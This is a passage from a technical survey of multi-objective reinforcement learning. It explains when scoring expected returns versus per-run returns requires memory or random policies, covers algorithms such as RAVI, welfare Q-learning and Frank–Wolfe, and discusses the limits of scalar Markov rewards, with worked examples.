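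The extra input also makes experiments harder to interpret, because an agent with more information might do better for reasons unrelated to ESR. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) controls for this by comparing two agents that both receive the accumulated reward as input. The ESR agent is trained with telescoping rewards. The control agent has a linear utility, so its telescoping rewards reduce to the ordinary weighted sum. If the control did as well as the ESR agent, the extra input would explain the improvement.

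### Why the best policy can be hard to find

The extended Bellman equation defines the best policy, but the number of possible reward totals can be enormous. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come arbitrarily close to the best policy for Nash welfare. Their proof uses the known hard problem of dividing indivisible goods.

That problem has m items and n users. User i values item j at uᵢⱼ and values a set of items at the sum of their individual values. The task is to give each item to one user so as to maximize the Nash welfare of the users' totals. Lee (2017) proved that this is APX-hard, meaning that for some constant factor above 1, guaranteeing a result within that factor of the optimum is NP-hard.

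Fan and colleagues turn any such problem into a decision process whose states are the items, arranged in a line. In state j the agent has n actions, one for each user. Action i gives item j to user i, yields reward uᵢⱼ on objective i and zero on the others, and moves to the next item. Each complete run divides the items among the users, and its return vector lists the users' totals. An efficient algorithm for near-optimal policies would therefore find near-optimal divisions, which Lee's result rules out unless P = NP.

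The difficulty in this proof is finding the right division of the goods. The environment is deterministic, so the difficulty doesn't come from risk. It doesn't come from a need for memory either, because the agent visits each state exactly once and a stationary deterministic policy can therefore carry out any division.

Giving each item to the user with the lower total so far doesn't always maximize the product of the final totals. For example, two users both value five items at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, and the items arrive in that order. Under this rule the totals end at 17 and 13, with a product of 221. The best division gives the first two items to one user and the rest to the other, for 15 each and a product of 225. To reach it, the agent has to give the second item to the user who is already ahead.

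Fan and colleagues note that the SER version is easier because an efficient algorithm can compute the best random policy. If a coin toss decides which of two users gets an indivisible item, each user gets half of it in expectation, so the item is divisible on average.

### Rounding the totals to a grid

Peng and colleagues give an algorithm for ESR, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), that approximately solves the extended Bellman equation when the environment's rules are known. RAVI rounds each accumulated total down to a multiple of some spacing α, which leaves a finite grid of totals. It computes the values for zero steps left by applying the aggregator to every grid point. It then works backwards through one step left, two steps left and so on, recording the best action for every combination of state and totals at each step.

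Each rounding removes less than α from each objective, so the combined loss over T steps and d objectives is less than d·T·α. The guarantee requires the aggregator to be uniformly continuous, which means that for any ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that changes in the totals that sum to less than δ move the score by less than ε, whatever the totals are. Peng and colleagues prove that with α = δ/(d·T), RAVI finds a policy whose ESR is within ε of the optimum.

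A score that jumps when a total reaches a threshold doesn't meet this condition, because an arbitrarily small rounding error can put a run on the wrong side of the threshold. A grid that is too coarse can also fail badly. If every step gives a reward of 0.3 and α is 1, the running total rounds down to zero after every step.

The running time follows from the size of the grid. There are about T/α possible values per objective, so about (T/α)^d combinations of totals. For each combination, RAVI considers every state, action and next state, and it repeats this for every time step. With |S| states and |A| actions, this takes about

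T·|S|²·|A|·(T/α)^d

operations. (The published bound leaves out the first factor of T, from the loop over time steps.) Checking every possible history separately would instead take time that grows like |S|^T.

The hardness proof and this guarantee are compatible because RAVI's running time grows exponentially with the number of objectives. If that number is fixed, the time grows polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps. In the hardness proof, however, the number of users grows with the problem. With 100 steps and a spacing of 1, there are about 10,000 combinations of totals for two objectives, 10 billion for five and 10²⁰ for ten. Dividing goods exactly equally between even two users is NP-hard when the values have many digits, but RAVI avoids this difficulty by allowing a small rounding error.

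Even with two objectives, the guarantee can require a lot of computation. For a sum of logarithms, with 1 added to each total, Peng and colleagues' formula gives a grid spacing of α = 0.0025 for 100 steps and an allowed error of 1. The grid then has 40,000 values per objective and 1.6 billion pairs. In experiments, they used spacings between 0.4 and 1.2 and still often found good policies, though a finer grid didn't always give a better one. RAVI can also process all grid points for a given time step in parallel, and it ran about 560 times faster on a GPU than on a CPU.

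For environments whose rules are unknown, Peng and colleagues describe a second algorithm. In each state, it takes the action it has tried least until it has good estimates of the rewards and transitions, then runs RAVI on the part of the environment it knows. The resources it needs again grow exponentially with the number of objectives. They prove a similar guarantee for this algorithm, but they tested only RAVI.

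### Welfare Q-learning and its shortcut

Fan and colleagues use a method that learns by trial and error, needs less computation and doesn't require a grid. It extends Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the future return after taking action a in state s. After each step, Q-learning moves the entry for that state and action towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the highest entry for the next state.

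In welfare Q-learning, each entry in the Q-table is a vector with one estimate per objective. To choose an action, the agent adds each action's entry to the reward accumulated so far, discounting both from the start of the run, and picks the action whose sum scores highest under the aggregator. But when it updates the table, it picks the best entry for the next state by applying the aggregator to estimated future reward alone. The table therefore doesn't need separate entries for each possible accumulated reward, but its estimates are for an agent that ignores the reward it has already received.

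This shortcut can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent with totals (0, 10) can either take (5, 0) and stop, or go through a door and then choose between (1, 1) and (10, 0). The aggregator is the product, and there is no discounting. The table records (1, 1) as the value of the door because, counting only future rewards, its product is 1 and the product of (10, 0) is 0. The agent adds its totals to this value and expects the door to lead to (1, 11), with a product of 11. Stopping leads to (5, 10), with a product of 50, so the agent stops. If it had gone through the door, it would have used its totals to choose (10, 0) and finished with (10, 10), a product of 100.

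Random outcomes cause another error, because each entry is an average. With the product as aggregator, an action that gives a reward of (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability has the entry (1.5, 1.5). An agent with no reward so far prefers this action to a guaranteed (1, 1), although the action's true ESR is zero. So the method chooses actions by applying the aggregator after averaging over the future, as SER does, even though its stated aim is ESR.

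Fan and colleagues say they have no guarantee of optimality. They do present a proof that the table converges for any welfare function, and they interpret the result as a lower estimate of the future rewards the agent can achieve. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* had proved convergence for linear preferences in 2019. Fan and colleagues' proof relies on the claim that each update, on average, brings any two tables closer together. This claim can fail with a nonlinear function, because two actions with almost equal scores can have very different vectors, and a tiny change in the table can switch which vector the update copies.

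A problem with one state is enough to show this. One action gives reward (1, 0), the other gives (0, 1), both return to the same state, and γ is 0.9. If the first action is best according to the table, the entries must be (10, 0) and (9, 1) to be consistent with the update rule. Their Nash welfare is 0 and 3, so the second action should be best. Starting from the second action leads to the same contradiction. The update rule therefore has no fixed point, which the proof requires. The algorithm may still settle, since small learning steps average over the switching, but showing that would need a different proof. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, it outscored a version that used the same table but ignored accumulated reward.

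### When the score depends on other runs

Under ESR, an agent that knows its state, reward totals and time left has enough information to choose well, because each run is scored separately. Under SER, a good decision can also depend on what happens in runs that never reach the current state. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, using a small task called Space Traders. A ship flies from planet A to planet B and back, with three ways to fly each leg.

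| Way of travelling | Chance of success | Average time, A to B | Average time, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |

The aim is to take as little time as possible while completing at least 88% of round trips. The best deterministic policy is to fly direct on the way out and indirect on the way back, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units on average. The reverse order has the same success rate but takes 19.9 units on average.

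Ding and colleagues first tested a version of Q-learning that augmented the state with the sum of expected rewards so far, which earlier work by Vamplew and others had recommended over actual rewards for SER. In 20 training runs, the agent found the best policy, direct out and indirect back, once and the reverse order 13 times. The error arises at planet B, where flying direct succeeds 90% of the time, above the 88% limit, and is faster than the indirect route. But if the ship also flew direct on the way out, one trip in ten has already failed, so the overall success rate is only 81%. The agent at B doesn't take those failed trips into account, so it always prefers to fly direct and then has to take the slow route out to stay above the limit.

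Part of the variation between runs came from noise, because a few lucky trips could push the estimated success rate of an unsafe policy above 88% and make it look best for a while. To remove this effect, Ding and colleagues repeated the experiment with a learning rate that shrank to zero. The agent then chose the reverse order in all 20 runs, so more accurate estimates made it settle on the wrong policy more reliably.

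They also tried three remedies:

| Method | Best policy found, constant learning rate | Best policy found, shrinking learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reward of −1 for a failed trip | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Statistics from all episodes | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Commitment to a whole policy at the start | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The penalty of −1 works because it makes the expected reward so far −0.1 after a direct flight out, so the agent at B can take that flight's risk into account. But this depends on where the penalty arrives. When Ding and colleagues added a stop on the direct route, so that failure came one step later, the agent did not find the best policy in any of 20 runs.

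The method with statistics from all episodes estimates how often the agent reaches each state and what it earns in episodes when it doesn't. Its perfect score was misleading, because the agent failed a variant with the time costs of the two journeys swapped. The best policy there was indirect out and direct back, but the agent still chose direct out and indirect back every time when the learning rate shrank. The statistics included exploratory trips that the final policy would never make, which made planet B look harder to reach than it was. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (Ding, 2022) also tested a version with a separate phase for collecting statistics, but it didn't solve the problem.

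An agent can avoid local decisions by comparing the average results of complete policies and committing to one. This is practical in Space Traders, which has two states and three actions, and therefore nine deterministic policies. With ten states, there would be 59,049. Ding and colleagues suggest that policy-gradient methods are more promising because they adjust the whole policy at once, but note that most of these methods produce stochastic policies, which are unacceptable in some applications.

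## Why scoring the average can require a random policy

Under SER, the best action in one state depends on what the policy earns in all the others, so it helps to describe the policy as a whole. The occupancy measure does this with a discounted count of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Each policy is then a point in a region with flat sides, and the shape of that region explains why the best policy sometimes has to choose actions at random.

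### Policies as points

The entry for action a in state s, written d(s, a), is the sum over time steps t = 0, 1, 2, … of γᵗ times the probability that the agent is in s and takes a at step t. For example, suppose a taxi starts in A and works forever, with γ = 0.9. If it always serves rides in A, d(A, serve) is 10 and the other entries are 0. If it drives to B immediately and serves there forever, d(A, drive) is 1 and d(B, serve) is 9.

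The expected return on each objective is a weighted sum of the entries, with that objective's rewards as the weights:

J = Σ r(s, a)·d(s, a)

The taxi that moves to B therefore has an expected return vector of (0, 9).

Not every list of numbers is an occupancy measure. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) set out the conditions in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (MDP is short for Markov decision process). No entry may be negative, and the visits to each state must match the arrivals there:

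Σₐ d(s, a) = (probability of starting in s) + γ·Σ P(s | s′, a′)·d(s′, a′)

Here P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking a′ in s′, and the second sum runs over all pairs of s′ and a′. These conditions are linear, so the lists that satisfy them form a polytope, a region with flat faces and corners. Each corner is the occupancy measure of a stationary deterministic policy. If a policy randomises in a state it visits, its occupancy measure is an average of two others, and a corner is never an average of other points in the region.

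SER applies the aggregator u to expected returns, which are linear in d. If u is concave, SER is therefore concave in d, and finding the best policy means maximising a concave function over a polytope, where every local optimum is global. SER may not be concave in the policy's own parameters, as Mutti and colleagues note. Researchers call this problem concave-utility reinforcement learning, or convex reinforcement learning when they minimise a convex function instead. This class of problems also includes goals with no natural reward vector, such as visiting all states equally often or matching an expert's visit frequencies.

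With a convex aggregator, such as the sum of the squared totals, some corner is always optimal, and so is some stationary deterministic policy. Every point in the polytope is a weighted average of corners, and a convex function's value at that point is at most the same weighted average of its values at the corners, which can't exceed the highest of them. For a concave function, the value at the point is at least that weighted average, so an average of corners can score higher than every corner.

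### Three actions and a coin

Kim and colleagues give an example in which scoring the average requires a random policy. An agent chooses once among three actions, which lead to the return vectors (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). The aggregator is the sum of the logarithms of the two totals, which equals the logarithm of their product.

| Policy | Average return vector | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (9, 1), or always (1, 9) | (9, 1) or (1, 9) | log 9 | log 9 |
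| Always (4, 4) | (4, 4) | log 16 | log 16 |
| Fair coin between (9, 1) and (1, 9) | (5, 5) | log 25 | log 9 |

Only the fair coin reaches log 25 under SER, because no other policy makes both average totals 5. The two totals add up to at most 10, so their product is at most 25, and it equals 25 only when both are 5.

Training an ordinary agent on a weighted sum of the objectives may not produce the optimal policy, even with well-chosen weights. The natural weights are the slopes of the aggregator at the optimum, which measure how much a small increase in each objective raises the score. The slope of log x is 1/x, so at (5, 5) both weights are 1/5. The weighted sum is then 2 for both (9, 1) and (1, 9), and 1.6 for (4, 4). These weights correctly rule out (4, 4), but the fair coin ties with choosing (9, 1) every time, which has an SER of only log 9. An agent that maximises the weighted sum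 perfectly could therefore end up with either policy.

Zahavy and colleagues prove that if no deterministic policy is optimal under an aggregator, then no fixed reward has exactly the same set of optimal policies, because every fixed reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy.

A concave aggregator doesn't always require randomness. If the middle action returned (6, 6) instead of (4, 4), choosing it every time would score log 36 and beat every mixture. Even when randomness helps, with two objectives some optimal policy mixes at most two deterministic ones. This is because the achievable return vectors form a polygon whose corners come from deterministic policies, and the best vectors lie on its edges, each of which joins two corners.

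Random choice can also improve both objectives at once. In Space Traders, the best deterministic policy under the 88% limit succeeds on 90% of trips and takes 14.5 units of time. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares it with a random policy that teleports out with probability 0.65, takes the indirect route out otherwise, and always takes the indirect route back. The random policy succeeds on 90.25% of trips and takes 13.2 units.

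### A reward that changes every round

Although no fixed reward selects the coin, a sequence of changing rewards can lead to it. The standard procedure is Frank–Wolfe, an optimisation method from the 1950s that replaces a curved objective with a linear one at each step. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) uses it to make an agent visit states as evenly as possible:

1. Start with any policy as the current mixture.
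2. Estimate how often the mixture visits each state.
3. Take the slopes of the objective at that estimate and use them as the reward.
4. Find a policy that is approximately optimal for this reward, with any ordinary planning method.
5. Add it to the mixture with a small weight η, and multiply the weights of the earlier policies by 1 − η.
6. Return to step 2.

In the exploration problem, the reward is high in states that the mixture of earlier policies has rarely visited, so each new policy goes to those states.

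In the three-action example, suppose the agent starts with the return vector (9, 1) and gives every policy in the mixture equal weight.

| Average so far | Weights on the two objectives | Reward for (9, 1) | Reward for (4, 4) | Reward for (1, 9) | Added next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | 0.11 and 1 | 2 | 4.44 | 9.11 | (1, 9) |
| (5, 5) | 0.20 and 0.20 | 2 | 1.60 | 2 | (9, 1), after a tie |
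| (6.33, 3.67) | 0.16 and 0.27 | 1.69 | 1.72 | 2.61 | (1, 9) |

The procedure then alternates between the outer actions, and the average approaches (5, 5). Each policy in the sequence scores only log 9 by itself. The solution is the mixture of these policies, so keeping only the last one would lose most of the benefit.

Zahavy and colleagues interpret such procedures as a game between two players. A concave function always lies on or below its tangents, so its value at any point is the lowest of the tangents' values there. Maximising SER is therefore equivalent to a game in which one player picks a policy and the other picks a tangent, which corresponds to a set of reward weights. The second player tries to minimise the first player's score, so it puts more weight on rewards that the policies so far have collected little of. If it always picks the tangent at the average of the policies so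 far, and the first player always responds with the best policy for those weights, the game reproduces Frank–Wolfe with all policies weighted equally.

The game also gives a guarantee for other algorithms. A player's average regret is how much worse it does per round than its best fixed choice in hindsight. Zahavy and colleagues show that the average of the policies falls short of the optimum by at most the sum of the two players' average regrets. For common algorithms this sum shrinks as 1/√K after K rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. Ordinary reward maximisation is "enough" in the sense of their title because any algorithm for it can play the first player's part, provided the reward keeps changing.

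*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) bounds the shortfall of a policy that picks uniformly at random among all the policies found during training. Because the aggregator is concave, this mixture scores at least as well as the average of the policies' separate scores. In the three-action example, the mixture scores log 25, while the separate scores average log 9.

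### Why memory doesn't help

A mixture seems to need memory, since the agent has to remember which policy it drew at the start of the run. In the discounted setting it can do without. For any policy, however complicated, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure and therefore the same SER. Its probability of taking action a in state s is the share of a in all the visits to s:

π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σₐ′ d(s, a′)

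Suppose the endless taxi tosses a fair coin at the start to decide between staying in A and moving to B. Averaging the two occupancy measures gives 5 for serving in A, 0.5 for driving away and 4.5 for serving in B. The taxi drives away on 0.5 of its 5.5 discounted visits to A, so the stationary policy with the same occupancy measure leaves A with probability 0.5/5.5 = 1/11 at each step and always serves in B. Its expected discounted number of visits to A is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 10/11) = 5.5, as required, and its expected return vector is (5, 4.5), the same as with the coin toss.

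Averaging the action probabilities instead would be a mistake. A taxi that leaves A with probability 1/2 at every step soon ends up in B, so its expected return vector is about (0.9, 8.2).

The construction works in general because the next state depends only on the current state and action. The occupancy measure of a policy with memory therefore satisfies the same equation relating visits to arrivals as that of a policy without memory. When γ is below 1, this equation has only one solution once the action probabilities in each state are fixed. The stationary policy above matches the overall action probabilities of the policy with memory in each state, so it has the same occupancy measure.

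*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) presents a proof as its main contribution, but the result for finite problems is much older. In *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs* (2023), Laroche and Tachet Des Combes say that textbooks have reported it for decades for countable state and action sets, and they extend it to continuous ones.

Two policies with the same occupancy measure can produce very different individual runs. The next table uses the product of the two totals as the aggregator and adds a deterministic taxi that counts its rides.

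| Policy for the endless taxi | Average return vector | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fair coin toss at the start | (5, 4.5) | 22.5 | 0 |
| Leave A with probability 1/11 at each step | (5, 4.5) | 22.5 | 14.0 |
| Serve seven rides in A, then move to B | (5.2, 4.3) | 22.46 | 22.46 |

The first two policies are optimal under SER. The third is nearly optimal without randomness because its clock lets it divide its time, whereas every stationary deterministic policy scores 0. Memory can therefore partly replace randomness under SER, but it can't improve on the best stationary randomised policy, while under ESR memory makes a large difference.

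This helps reconcile some conflicting statements. Roijers and colleagues write that policies can potentially benefit from the reward history whether or not the designer allows randomness. For discounted SER, that is true of deterministic policies but not stochastic ones. Mertens and colleagues write that agents "generally need both memory-based and stochastic policies". That holds for objectives that combine ESR with SER, as theirs do, but SER alone doesn't require both.

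If a run has a fixed number of steps, the result holds only when the state includes the time left. For example, the three-step taxi can match its fair coin by leaving A with probability 1/2 at the first step and never afterwards, but not by using the same probability at every step.

Without discounting, even a random stationary policy may not be enough. *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, 2019) scores the average reward vector along one very long run and shows that every stationary policy can fall short of the optimum by an amount that doesn't vanish with time. If the taxi leaves each neighbourhood with probability ε at every step, it spends a share ε of its time driving, so it serves each neighbourhood in a share (1 − ε)/2 of the steps. A smaller ε wastes less time, but at ε = 0 the taxi never leaves A. A taxi that makes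 each stay longer than the last can make the share of time it spends driving approach zero and still divide its time equally between the neighbourhoods. Cheung shows that switching too often wastes time on travel, while switching too rarely leaves the totals unbalanced for long periods.

### How many runs the average covers

Suppose the aggregator scores the average return over n episodes, and the policy tosses a coin afresh for each episode. As n grows, the policy's score rises from its ESR value towards its SER value, as it did in the three-step taxi example.

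| Episodes in the batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin between (9, 1) and (1, 9) | log 9 | log 15 | log 18.3 | log 23.3 | log 25 |
| Always (4, 4) | log 16 | log 16 | log 16 | log 16 | log 16 |

With two episodes, the coin gives two matching outcomes half the time, which scores log 9, and one of each otherwise, which scores log 25. The average score is log 15, so (4, 4) is better. With three episodes, all three outcomes match a quarter of the time. Otherwise they split two to one, which scores about log 23.2, so the coin's average score is higher than that of (4, 4).

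The best policy can change gradually as n grows. With two episodes, choosing each outer action about 8% of the time scores log 16.04, very slightly better than always choosing (4, 4). All these figures assume that the agent can't coordinate its choices across episodes. If it could remember its last choice, it would alternate between (9, 1) and (1, 9) and score log 25 after every even number of episodes.

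Mutti and colleagues tested how much an agent can lose by optimising for its average behaviour over infinitely many runs when it will have only one. They computed the best policy for each criterion in three small problems, about exploration, investment and imitation. In the exploration problem, the agent has six steps in which to visit three states as evenly as possible. The best policy for a single run is deterministic and uses the history of visited states to spread its visits evenly every time. The best policy for the average randomises in all three states, so some of its runs are uneven. In the imitation problem, the single-run policy matches the expert's visit frequencies exactly on every run, while the policy for the average sometimes misses them. Mutti and colleagues chose the simplest problems they could, so the experiments show that the loss occurs but not how large it usually is.

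Their bound on the loss shrinks like 1/√n, but it is too loose to be informative when n is small. For three states, six steps and 95% confidence, suppose the objective changes by at most 1 for each unit of total change in the visit frequencies. The total change can't exceed 2, so the loss can't either. But the bound doesn't fall below 2 until the agent has more than 5,000 runs.

The single-run problem is also harder to solve. For a general function of the visit frequencies, Mutti and colleagues treat each possible history as a state, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. For return vectors, the running totals and the time left are enough. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search instead of computing a complete policy in advance. The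 search simulates possible futures from the agent's current situation and picks the next action from the results. This method outperformed the baselines in the paper's experiments.

### The bias from sampled averages

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters a little at a time in whichever direction raises the score. By the chain rule, the direction for an aggregator f of the expected returns J₁, J₂ and so on is

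∇f(J) = Σₘ (slope of f in objective m, at J) × ∇Jₘ

The slopes act as weights on the objectives, like the changing weights in Frank–Wolfe. But they depend on the true expected returns, which the agent can only estimate by averaging over sampled episodes. Computing the slopes from this estimate gives biased weights, even if the estimate itself is unbiased, for the same reason that ESR and SER differ.

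Suppose the aggregator is the sum of logarithms, so each weight is 1 divided by the expected return. The first objective returns 9 or 1 with equal probability and the second always returns 5. Both have an expected return of 5, so both weights should be 0.2. The second weight is always correct. The first is too large on average, by an amount that depends on the number of episodes in the estimate:

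| Episodes averaged | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight on the noisy objective | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.216 | 0.201 |

With one episode per estimate, the agent gives up as much as 2.8 units of the steady objective for one unit of the noisy one, although the correct trade is one for one. More updates don't remove this error, because every update has the same bias. Linear aggregation avoids the bias because its weights are constants.

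*Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (2021) proves that this kind of gradient estimate is biased and that a policy-gradient method can still converge to the global optimum. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) shows that keeping the bias small takes large batches. If all we know about the aggregator's slopes is that they change at a bounded rate, the bias from B episodes can be as large as order 1/√B, so the agent needs about 1/ε² episodes per update to reduce it to ε. Existing guarantees for policy gradients therefore require about 1/ε⁴ samples in total to come within ε of the best score, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning needs about 1/ε².

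Ganesh and Aggarwal close this gap with multi-level Monte Carlo, a technique that usually draws small batches and only occasionally a large one. The agent picks a level q with probability 1/2^q and samples 2^q episodes. It then estimates the weight as

(weight from one episode) + 2^q × (weight from all 2^q episodes − weight from the first half of them)

Multiplying by 2^q exactly offsets the low probability of drawing level q, so in expectation each level contributes the weight from a batch of 2^q minus the weight from a batch half that size. The sum of these differences telescopes to the expected weight from the largest batch allowed.

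If ε is 0.01, Ganesh and Aggarwal's formula caps the batch at 10,000 episodes, so the largest usable batch is 2¹³ = 8,192. If the agent draws a higher level, it uses the estimate from one episode. Level q has probability 1/2^q and uses 2^q episodes, so each level adds one episode to the expected number per update. The agent therefore uses about 13 episodes per update on average and gets the same bias as with a batch of 8,192. Its estimates are noisier, however, because the multiplier gives the rare large batches a large weight. Ganesh and Aggarwal prove that the total number of episodes is still of order 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, which matches the best possible rate for a single reward.

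They also prove that many aggregators don't need this technique. If the aggregator's second derivatives also change at a bounded rate, the largest part of the bias cancels and the rest shrinks like 1/B, so ordinary averaging achieves the 1/ε² rate too. In the example above, going from 10 episodes to 100 cuts the error from 0.016 to about 0.001, which is consistent with 1/B. The sum of logarithms meets the condition on second derivatives as long as every expected return stays above some positive floor. The multi-level method therefore matters mainly for aggregators whose curvature changes abruptly. Neither theorem covers the minimum of the totals, because its slopes jump wherever two totals are equal.

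Both theorems also make assumptions about the policy. The policy class must be able to represent good policies, or some error never goes away. Every direction of change in the parameters must always have a noticeable effect on the agent's choices. The common softmax policies, which turn a score for each action into a probability, don't meet this second condition. When such a policy is nearly deterministic, changing the scores has almost no effect on the agent's choices.

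## What a single scalar reward can and cannot express

No fixed reward makes the fair-coin policy in the three-action problem the only optimal one. For most aims, though, some fixed reward might still be enough, and designers could then use standard algorithms without an aggregator. The usual candidate is a Markov reward, a single number given at each step that depends only on the current transition. Whether such a reward can express an aim depends partly on how we define "express".

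### The best policy or the whole ranking

In a weak sense, a reward expresses an aim if it makes the desired policy optimal. Every stationary deterministic policy passes this test, as Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. The reward is 0 for the action that the policy takes in each state and −1 for any other action. But the designer has to know the policy before writing this reward, so the reward doesn't help find it. Some aims fail even this test. "Play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" can't be the only optimal policy, and "always go in the same direction" fails because if left and right are both optimal, so is any mixture of them.

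On a stronger reading, the reward must reproduce the whole policy ordering, the ranking of all policies from worst to best. Skalse and Abate prefer this reading because training in a complex environment, such as a robotics task, rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must correctly rank the imperfect policies it does find.

Suppose three actions return (9, 1), (6, 6) and (1, 9), and the aim is to maximise the sum of the logarithms of the two average totals. Adding each action's two entries gives scalar rewards of 10, 12 and 10, which correctly makes (6, 6) optimal. But if an agent never discovers (6, 6), it gets an average reward of 10 whether it flips a fair coin between the other two actions or always chooses (9, 1), although the true scores are log 25 and log 9.

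The stronger reading is arguably too strict, because a reward fails if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if training would never produce either of them. In practice, it matters more how much an agent loses by training on the best available Markov reward, which Skalse and Abate leave to future work.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) raises a deeper objection to defining goals by behaviour, arguing that if the goal already specifies the best behaviour, little is left for intelligence to work out. A ranking of policies can also include preferences between two policies that differ only in what they do in a state neither reaches. This second problem doesn't affect the theorem below on several objectives, because such policies have the same expected returns.

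### Why only weighted sums reduce to one reward

Skalse and Abate consider any ranking of policies that depends only on their expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ. This includes SER with any aggregator. They prove that if some Markov reward with the same discount factor reproduces the ranking in a given environment, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

Under the sum of logarithms, always choosing (9, 1) ties with always choosing (1, 9), so a scalar reward that reproduces this tie gives both policies the same expected return. The coin's expected return is the average of the two, so it ties as well. Under SER, however, the coin is strictly better, so no scalar reward can reproduce the SER ranking of all three policies.

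The general proof uses the occupancy measure. Expected return under any Markov reward is linear in the occupancy measure, and so are J₁, …, Jₖ. Policies with the same J₁, …, Jₖ tie in the ranking, so they must also tie under the new reward. A linear function that never varies while J₁, …, Jₖ stay fixed can only be a weighted sum of them, apart from a constant. (The published proof cites a lemma that the set of occupancy measures is open. This is false in general, since the set includes its boundary, but the argument needs only one interior point.)

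Skalse and Abate also offer the intuition that an agent maximising the smaller of two totals may need to remember what it has already received to choose its next action, which is never necessary with a Markov reward. This intuition explains the difficulty with ESR, but their theorem concerns SER, where some stationary policy is always as good as any policy with memory if the returns are discounted.

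The theorem covers several natural aims, including maximising the smallest expected return, maximising the number of expected returns that reach their thresholds, and giving one objective strict priority over another. None of these reduces to a Markov reward except in degenerate cases, such as when the same objective has the smallest return under every policy.

### Harsanyi's theorem and what each placement gives up

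The result resembles a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose each member of a group ranks lotteries over outcomes by expected utility, the group does too, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. In reinforcement learning, the members correspond to objectives and the outcomes to trajectories. Skalse and Abate note that their theorem doesn't simply follow from Harsanyi's, because there can be infinitely many trajectories and policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them.

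A nonlinear aggregator therefore violates one of Harsanyi's premises, and which one depends on whether it is applied before or after taking the expectation. SER satisfies the premise about unanimous indifference but violates expected utility for the group, since a coin toss between two equally good options can be better than either. ESR does the reverse. With the product as the aggregator, for example, ESR ranks a certain (1, 1) above an equal chance of (2, 0) or (0, 2), although the expected return for each objective is 1 in both cases.

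### Why a transformed return needs more than a new reward

A designer who wants a cautious agent might try to replace the reward with another single reward whose return is a concave function of the original return. Suppose the function is the square root and γ is 0.9. A reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 10, so the new return should be √10, or about 3.16, which requires a new reward of about 0.316 per step. A step whose reward was 0 must still have reward 0. A reward of 1 followed by zeros originally gave a return of 1, so its new return should also be 1, but it is only about 0.316.

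Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if two Markov rewards share a discount factor of at least 0.5 and rank all sequences of transitions in the same order, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. This rules out logarithmic, exponential, power and quadratic utilities of the return.

The 0.5 comes from comparing sequences of three transitions, which have a low, a middle and a high reward. If γ is at least 0.5, each step's discount weight is no larger than all later weights combined. Sequences of low and high rewards can then produce every discounted total between all low and all high, much as binary digits can express every fraction between 0 and 1. One of these sequences therefore has the same total as the middle reward repeated forever. This tie must also hold under the second reward function, which fixes its middle value relative to the other two.

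Skalse and Abate leave open whether this condition on γ is necessary, but some condition on γ is. With γ = 0.3 and rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the first step where two sequences differ always determines which is better, because later steps can contribute a difference of at most 0.43 times that step's weight. Raising the middle reward to 0.55 leaves every ranking unchanged, even though the new return isn't an affine function of the old one. In practice γ is usually 0.9 or more, so this hardly matters.

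The theorem concerns rankings of all sequences, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. It has exceptions if only the possible sequences count. In a tree-shaped environment, only one route leads to each state, so the state determines the total reward so far. A Markov reward can then equal the change in the transformed total at each step, whatever the transformation. Skalse and Abate set this case aside because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the same reward would lead to different behaviour in other environments.

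### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective. One counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every policy ordering that the other can. They settled all 289 ordered pairs, considering only stationary policies. Each of the following has limits:

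| Type of objective | How it scores a policy | An ordering it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a logical formula is true of the trajectory | A strict ranking of three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment |
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | A preference between policies whose results differ only early on |
| Reward machine | Expected discounted reward, where the reward also depends on a small finite memory | Some orderings in which a tiny change of policy makes the score jump |
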